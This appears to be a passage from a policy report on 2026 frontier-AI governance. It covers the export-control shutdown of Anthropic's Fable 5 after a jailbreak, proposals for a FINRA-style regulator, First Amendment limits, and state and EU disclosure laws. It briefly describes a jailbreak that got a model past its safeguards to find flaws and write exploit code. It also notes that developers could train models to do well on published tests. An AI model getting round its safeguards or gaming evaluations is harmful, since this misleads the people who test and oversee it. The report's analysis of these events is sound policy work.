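Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order kept the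 clause stating that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Unlike a drug company, a developer could give the NSA access to a model and then release it even if the agency's testers were alarmed by what they found. The tests covered only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify for review. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because five leading developers already let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release.

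Görgen mainly objected to the choice of the NSA. The FDA makes its rules in public and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies work in secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to do well on a published test, and attackers could learn from it. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the standard a model has to meet.

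Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued in Politico's newsletter Digital Future Daily that a barrier to release does not address the risks of internal use. She said it also lengthens the time in which a company has a powerful model that outside experts cannot examine.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

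Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

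The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's version, in which the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

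Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It later tested the second claim, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found all the flaws and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5.

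If those tests are right, the order took very little away from attackers. Anthropic ran them on its own product, but the government has published no evidence against them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He didn't say what the evaluation found.

Many people suspected a political motive for the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by naming it a "supply-chain risk". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers those sanctions unconstitutional retaliation and notes that a court temporarily blocked them. It suggests the June order may have been another attempt at punishment, but the evidence is mixed. Commerce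 took no action against other models with similar abilities, which looks like bias. But the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had good reason to want Fable to succeed.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation.

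Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for these export controls. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

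The regulation was a poor fit for an order that also covered users in Britain and Canada. A bigger difficulty is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. The user sends text to Anthropic's computers and receives text back, while the model's weights stay on those computers. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

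Commerce could reply that a foreign company might gradually obtain the technology by training its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because export rules for foreign nationals in the United States already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

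Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberweapon, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not tell the controlled answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before the court had ruled, so it is unclear whether the department could lawfully issue a similar order again.

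### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones had justified a worldwide shutdown.

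The company also promised to give officials more access to important new models and their safeguards before release, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks, based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale may be the most useful result of the dispute. With it, officials would have had some basis for a milder response, because a jailbreak that only reproduces what other models already do would score low on added ability.

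Commerce had by then shown other developers what powers it could use. On 25 June, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cited a source who said the White House had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It was the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied the next day but made clear that it did not like releasing models this way.

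The government ended that restriction in July. A White House official then denied having given OpenAI any approval, saying the company did not need one (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That was legally correct, but Kessler was franker with the House committee. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Sacks's fear about voluntary reviews had come true within weeks, although he defended the order against Anthropic.

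### Compared with a drug suspension and an aircraft grounding

American officials can stop the use of a drug or an aircraft just as quickly. If a drug is an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend its approval at once. The secretary must offer the company a prompt hearing, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. In 1977 the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. He gave patients about three months to change treatment. Some doctors sued, and a court upheld the decision.

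The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 with a short public order covering every American operator. Its stated reason was that wreckage and satellite data had revealed similarities between the two crashes. Before lifting the ban, it published the changes it intended to require and invited comments.

| | Drug suspension | Aircraft grounding | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
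| Legal test | Imminent hazard to public health | Unsafe condition or air safety emergency | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use |
| Reasons | Public | Public | Private letter without details of the jailbreak |
| Challenge | Hearing, then appeals court | Appeals court | Limited, since Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary court review |
| Way back | Outcome of the hearing | Published repairs | Private negotiation |

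Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about many of the same gaps in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had relied on, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the order. The FAA would have answered most of these questions in the order itself.

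The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that strongly dislikes FDA-style approval, argued that the improvised process was in some ways worse. An agency acting under a statute has to give public reasons and allow appeals, while Anthropic had to bargain with the White House.

The order also does badly on the European Commission's tests of consistency and proportionality. Commerce restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws. Whether the order was proportionate depends partly on whose account is right. If Anthropic did refuse to fix the jailbreak, officials had already tried the milder step of asking for a fix.

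Published standards and rights of appeal don't guarantee a good decision. The FAA had both after the first MAX crash, and it still let the aircraft fly until a second crash killed 157 more people. Nor is it unusual for officials to get their way by threatening to use their powers. Most drug recalls are formally voluntary, and companies act because they know the FDA has stronger powers in reserve. The June case was unusual because nobody outside the government could tell what would cause it to use its powers.

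### Proposals for an industry-funded regulator

By July the companies and some officials wanted a more regular process. Several of them proposed copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known version. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes his plan, in which developers would fund a body to test frontier models, with independent experts on its board. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, models could be required to pass them before being distributed in the United States. Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped prepare a similar plan, under which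 the new regulator would report to the SEC. Even Sacks thought the idea better than direct regulation.

The best argument for such a body is that it could afford the necessary staff. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts a good AI engineer's pay at about $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. CAISI was poorly placed to compete for them. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

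FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. A consultancy found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. A former head of enforcement said that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to making the tests voluntary at first, and wanted a definite timetable for making them mandatory, with independent audits.

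Thomas proposes ways to keep such a regulator from serving its members' interests. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the regulator. The source of funding matters because FINRA can survive offending one of its thousands of member firms, but a body funded by half a dozen AI developers could lose much of its budget if one of them fought it.

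A regulator of this kind would also avoid one weakness in the way the FAA delegates work to Boeing, because the engineers who judge a model would not work for the company that made it. But many would have come from AI companies and might hope to return, so some of the pressure to favor those companies would remain.

### The unpublished framework and the White House Accord

On 1 August, the administration finished the review framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed this but would not describe the contents. The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies but did not publish it.

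In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the review framework to be released. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. A small company planning a powerful model therefore could not find out how the government would review it, while its largest competitors could. Critics who think approval protects incumbents usually assume that newcomers can read the rules, so secrecy adds to the disadvantage they describe.

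On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The first firm dates came on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work about a month before they have a common standard. They can begin by checking security and records, but passing an early audit will show only that a company meets whatever standard its auditor chose.

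The accord is still voluntary, so an auditor who finds something alarming cannot stop a release. As of early December, no law yet allowed the federal government to approve or refuse a frontier model.

### Approval as prior restraint

Congress could pass a law requiring review before release, but opponents say it would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before saying something. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a state shut down a newspaper for scandalous articles. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

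The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that a model is an information product, more like a publication than a drug, and that the law should punish harm after it occurs, as it does with fraud and defamation.

The argument works only if the First Amendment covers what a model produces. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi, 2026) gives two reasons to think it does. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. The second is that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should respond, much as a website does when it decides which posts to show. The Supreme Court treated that kind of choice by websites as protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

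Courts may not extend *Moody* that far. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to an AI tool. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

The older cases on software are also inconclusive. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court and an appeals panel both agreed that his source code was speech, but the panel limited its ruling to code that people can read. The panel's ruling never became binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms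 but not its weights, which are instructions only to a machine.

Even if a model's output is speech, the government may sometimes review speech in advance. States used to license films before cinemas could show them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court allowed this only with strict safeguards. The censor had to either license the film or go to court within a short fixed time, the court had to rule promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected.

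The last of those safeguards puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas Hassett's proposal and the strong precautionary principle put it on the developer. If judges applied *Freedman* in full, they would strike down an FDA-style law that required developers to prove their models safe.

Courts might not fully apply the First Amendment's safeguards against prior restraint to model reviews, because the Supreme Court has relaxed them for permits that do not depend on what people say, such as those for large events in a public park. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech, but upheld the order because it targeted what the program did. A regulator that tests whether a model can break into a bank's computers could make the same argument. A regulator that also rejects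 models for being biased or misleading would be judging the opinions in their output, and would probably lose in court.

Mark and Scher expect courts to accept model approval as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards, if Congress clearly authorises it. They think secrecy rules for AI research would face a much harder test, like the one in the Pentagon Papers case, where the government had to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The constitutional objection is therefore much stronger against a requirement to prove a general-purpose model safe in every respect than against a review limited to a few dangerous abilities, with a deadline and quick access to a court.

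### Public power in private hands

Another objection to a regulator like FINRA is that a private body should not exercise government power over its competitors or members. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940, the Court upheld a different coal law, under which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, change or reject them.

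Courts still look for that kind of supervision. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against a private horse-racing regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could not modify the regulator's rules, and Congress promptly gave the commission that power. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

Thomas's design takes account of this doctrine. The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, could write its own if the industry body failed to act, and could enforce the rules directly. This should satisfy the courts, but it gives up some of the speed that made a private body attractive. If the body could not expel or suspend a member without government review, the agency would have to make any urgent decision to stop a release, and it would need its own experts to do so.

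Careful drafting also cannot resolve the disagreement over whether elected officials should be able to dismiss the private board. Thomas likes that a president could not do so, now that presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. That protection has obvious appeal after the dispute over Fable. But critics of private regulators object to letting a board that no elected official can dismiss decide which models Americans may use.

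### Acting without an approval law

The government had no approval law, so when it thought a risk was urgent, officials used a law about foreigners instead. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have helped fix it. A law written for dangerous models would have let officials restrict the hacking abilities and leave the rest of the model running.

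Officials also had an earlier chance to object. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Because the process was voluntary, no official had to say whether the model was acceptable. Required approval would have forced someone to decide before hundreds of millions of people had access, and to explain any later change of mind. Officials might still have missed Amazon's jailbreak, since testers had already spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses.

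Some people would still prefer improvisation to a permanent regulator. The shutdown lasted 18 days, far less than most drug reviews, and ended with better-defined safeguards. An agency with formal procedures might have taken longer to let Fable return, and it could also have been vulnerable to political pressure. These are good reasons to keep an approval law narrow, but not to rely on export controls, because the next administration can send the same letter to any company it dislikes, and a company with 90 minutes to comply has no time to challenge it in court.

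War on the Rocks, a national security publication, blamed the lack of a trusted process for evaluating the jailbreak claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. Congress could create such a process without setting up an FDA for AI. It could let an agency suspend a specified dangerous ability immediately, require the agency to show the developer its evidence within a few days, and make the suspension lapse unless a court extended it. The agency would still act only after someone had discovered the danger, which is too late if the model has already helped an attacker or its weights are public.

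## Laws that require disclosure and audits instead of approval

Several governments have passed laws on frontier models that do not require anyone to approve the models. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

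The table compares them with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed.

| Law | What triggers it | Before release | Who judges safety | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission's decision | Test the model and reduce its risks | Developer, then the Commission | The Commission |
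| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Safeguards, starting before training | Developer, then a court | A court |
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Developer | Nobody |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | As in California | Developer | Nobody |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | As in California | Developer, with outside audits from 2028 | Nobody |
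| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger firms | Publish a report on the model | Developer, plus a licensed verifier for the biggest firms | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of what it can do or how many people use it.

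The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details and names four risks that developers have to examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the code decides in advance how much risk it will accept, leaves a margin for error, and promises not to go ahead if a model exceeds the limit. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators, and must send a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

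The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a release goes ahead unless the Commission acts. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to test models itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

### Whether the Act is precautionary

The AI Act's articles do not name the precautionary principle, though people often praise or criticise the Act for applying it. The preamble to the code's safety chapter does name it. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. That definition suits dangers that people can estimate, whereas the Commission's guidelines of 2000 reserved precaution for risks too uncertain to determine.

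The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, because legislators considered them wrong. More research would not have changed their minds, so these bans are not really precautionary, although they look like the most precautionary part of the Act.

The duties for frontier models have a better claim to being precautionary. A developer has to investigate a model because its training run was large, before anyone has evidence that the model is dangerous. In Randall's formula, the required level of evidence (E) is close to zero. A developer that thinks its model should be exempt also has to make the case for that. Stopping or changing a model requires more evidence. The Commission can demand new safeguards only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". So the Act is a weak form of the principle, much stricter about investigation than about restraint.

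The Act's preamble lists problems of human control, and models that copy themselves, among the possible systemic risks, and loss of control is one of the four in the code. Druzin and colleagues are therefore a little harsh when they object that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. A more serious gap is that the duties apply only to models placed on the European market, so a developer that uses a model only for its own research may have no duties to the Commission.

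### SB 1047 and its replacement

California's legislature came closer to the strong form in 2024. SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", according to a legislative analysis that Druzin and colleagues quote. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disasters, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

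The bill would not have required developers to get anyone's permission. If a developer broke the rules and created an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sued before any harm occurred, but would have had to prove the case. Critics who compared the bill with drug approval were therefore exaggerating. But the bill did follow the precautionary principle, because it would have required safeguards against a danger that nobody could yet demonstrate.

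Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but requires much less. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic risk.

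In one respect, SB 53 is like the American drug law of 1906, which let officials act against a false label but not against a truthfully labelled poison. A developer breaks SB 53 if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk or ignores its own framework. But it can release a model that it truthfully reports could help someone build a weapon, as long as its framework never promised to hold such a model back. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't let it block a release.

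Disclosure still puts some pressure on companies. Once a company publishes its framework, it has to defend it to customers, journalists and courts if it is weak, or live up to it if it is strong. How much pressure this creates depends on what officials do with the reports. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance around the world.

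### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace most of its text, including the prohibition, with rules based on California's. The New York law is still stricter than California's about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state.

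From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in a state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 1047 would have started audits two years earlier. Auditors can catch a company that does not follow its framework, but they may not examine the tests on a model until the public is already using its successor. Anthropic, for example, went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 within a year.

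### A federal bill with licensed verifiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) traces the bill to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

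Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours. A large developer would also need a safety framework and an auditor to check its compliance each year. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

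The verifier would have a harder job than the auditor because it would have to decide whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

This resembles the FDA's test for drugs, but a verifier would have no clinical trials to rely on. It would have to weigh all the possible benefits of a general-purpose model against the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The bill does not prescribe a method for doing this, and each verifier would propose its own when applying for a licence. Two verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

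The bill's definition also leaves out the option of waiting. It compares the model with no model at all, but it is often more useful to compare it with the same model released later and better tested. In the earlier example, a safe model was worth 100 and a dangerous one −10,000, so the benefits of going ahead at once outweigh the risk as long as the chance of danger is below about 1%. At 0.5%, going ahead is worth about 50, so the model passes, but waiting a year for the better test is worth about 76. The definition also includes no margin of safety, so a model with large enough expected benefits could pass despite a considerable chance of catastrophe.

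Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

### Whether the bill would let anyone stop a release

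Section 5, which sets out the verifier's work, gives no one the power to stop a release. The verifier reports at least every six months, on a schedule that need not match the developer's launches. If it recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. A court could order a developer to cooperate with the process, but a developer with an unfavourable report could still release its model. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might make the verifier's advice harder to ignore. Section 6 adds only that bigger developers must meet the duties of smaller ones as well as their own.

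Section 8 of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. The bill defines "imminent" as present or impending, and applies the word to the risk, not the harm. On a literal reading, the Secretary could act against any model that poses such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away, though a court might well read the provision more narrowly.

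The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

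This process is far more orderly than the letter that shut down Fable 5, but the bill would not have fixed everything that went wrong in June. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Another 18-day shutdown like Fable's could begin and end without a published explanation or an ordinary court hearing, although Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

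Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose. They could still try to justify such a letter on other grounds, such as foreign espionage.

In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor. The bill is not law, and its sponsors will have to start again if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends.

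### Models below the threshold

Almost all these laws use training compute to identify dangerous models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter in the same discussion guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more.

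SB 1047 would not have covered the smaller models, and neither would the laws of California, New York and Illinois or the federal bill. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it would have to publish risk assessments only for models above the threshold. California's law would not require it to report losing control of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

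The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations would cover that model, and the Commission could designate an even smaller one that was dangerous. So Newsom was right that a size threshold could give a false sense of security, though SB 53 has the same weakness.

The federal bill would make the problem harder to fix. The Commerce Department would have to review the threshold every two years, taking account of better training methods, but it could only raise the threshold, even though better methods are a reason to lower it. If they make training three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about two years. Section 8 applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against a smaller model, however capable. States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting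 duties on developers of AI models of any size.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's proposal to lower the training compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. He said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

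David Sacks had attacked the lower threshold a few days earlier. He said it was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations he associated with leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures undermine the comparison with leading models, at least for Anthropic. The concern about smaller developers is reasonable if the threshold is the only test. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many companies can afford. Anthropic's proposal would exempt most of them because it covers only developers that also have high revenue or spending.

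### Revenue, spending and measured capability

Revenue is easy to check, and a company with $500 million of it can afford to write reports. But revenue measures success in selling AI, and a well-funded laboratory could build a very capable model before selling anything. The federal bill counts a developer as large only if it has both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and earned nothing would escape the framework and the audits, though not the emergency power. Anthropic's proposal requires only one of the two, so it would cover this laboratory.

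Spending is a better sign of ambition, but any fixed spending threshold soon goes out of date. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that presumably went on serving customers, which the federal bill would not count. Even so, Anthropic could soon spend in a few months an amount that the bill treats as very large over three years. If costs keep rising across the industry, more and more ordinary firms will exceed a spending threshold, while a fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

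A threshold based on capability would directly address what matters. Capability can rise while other measures barely change. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of test results.

Somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. That is too late for any duty that should begin before training, and it gives a developer a reason to test badly. The tests are also falling behind what models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the research organisation METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

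The right compute threshold depends on what the law requires for models above it. If developers only have to run tests and publish a report, including a harmless model takes some of its developer's time and money, while leaving out a dangerous one could lead to deaths. That favours a threshold of 10²⁵ for disclosure, with an exemption for small firms and a power to designate dangerous models that the law would otherwise miss. Requiring developers to wait for approval would do more harm each time the law covered a harmless model, so legislators would have a reason to set a higher threshold or limit the law to models that had shown a dangerous ability.

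## Delaying or banning the training of more capable models

A compute threshold determines which duties come with a larger model, but it doesn't prohibit developers from training one. AI companies have sometimes held back voluntarily, usually for weeks. Campaigners and a few members of Congress want the law to ban some kinds of training.

### How safety frameworks work

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

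The developer identifies a way a model might cause a disaster, then defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that becomes a serious risk. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological or similar weapon. Testers look for the ability before release, and often during training. If the model has it, the developer must guard the weights more closely and block dangerous uses.

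Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in biology could help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. METR found that nine of the twelve companies had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

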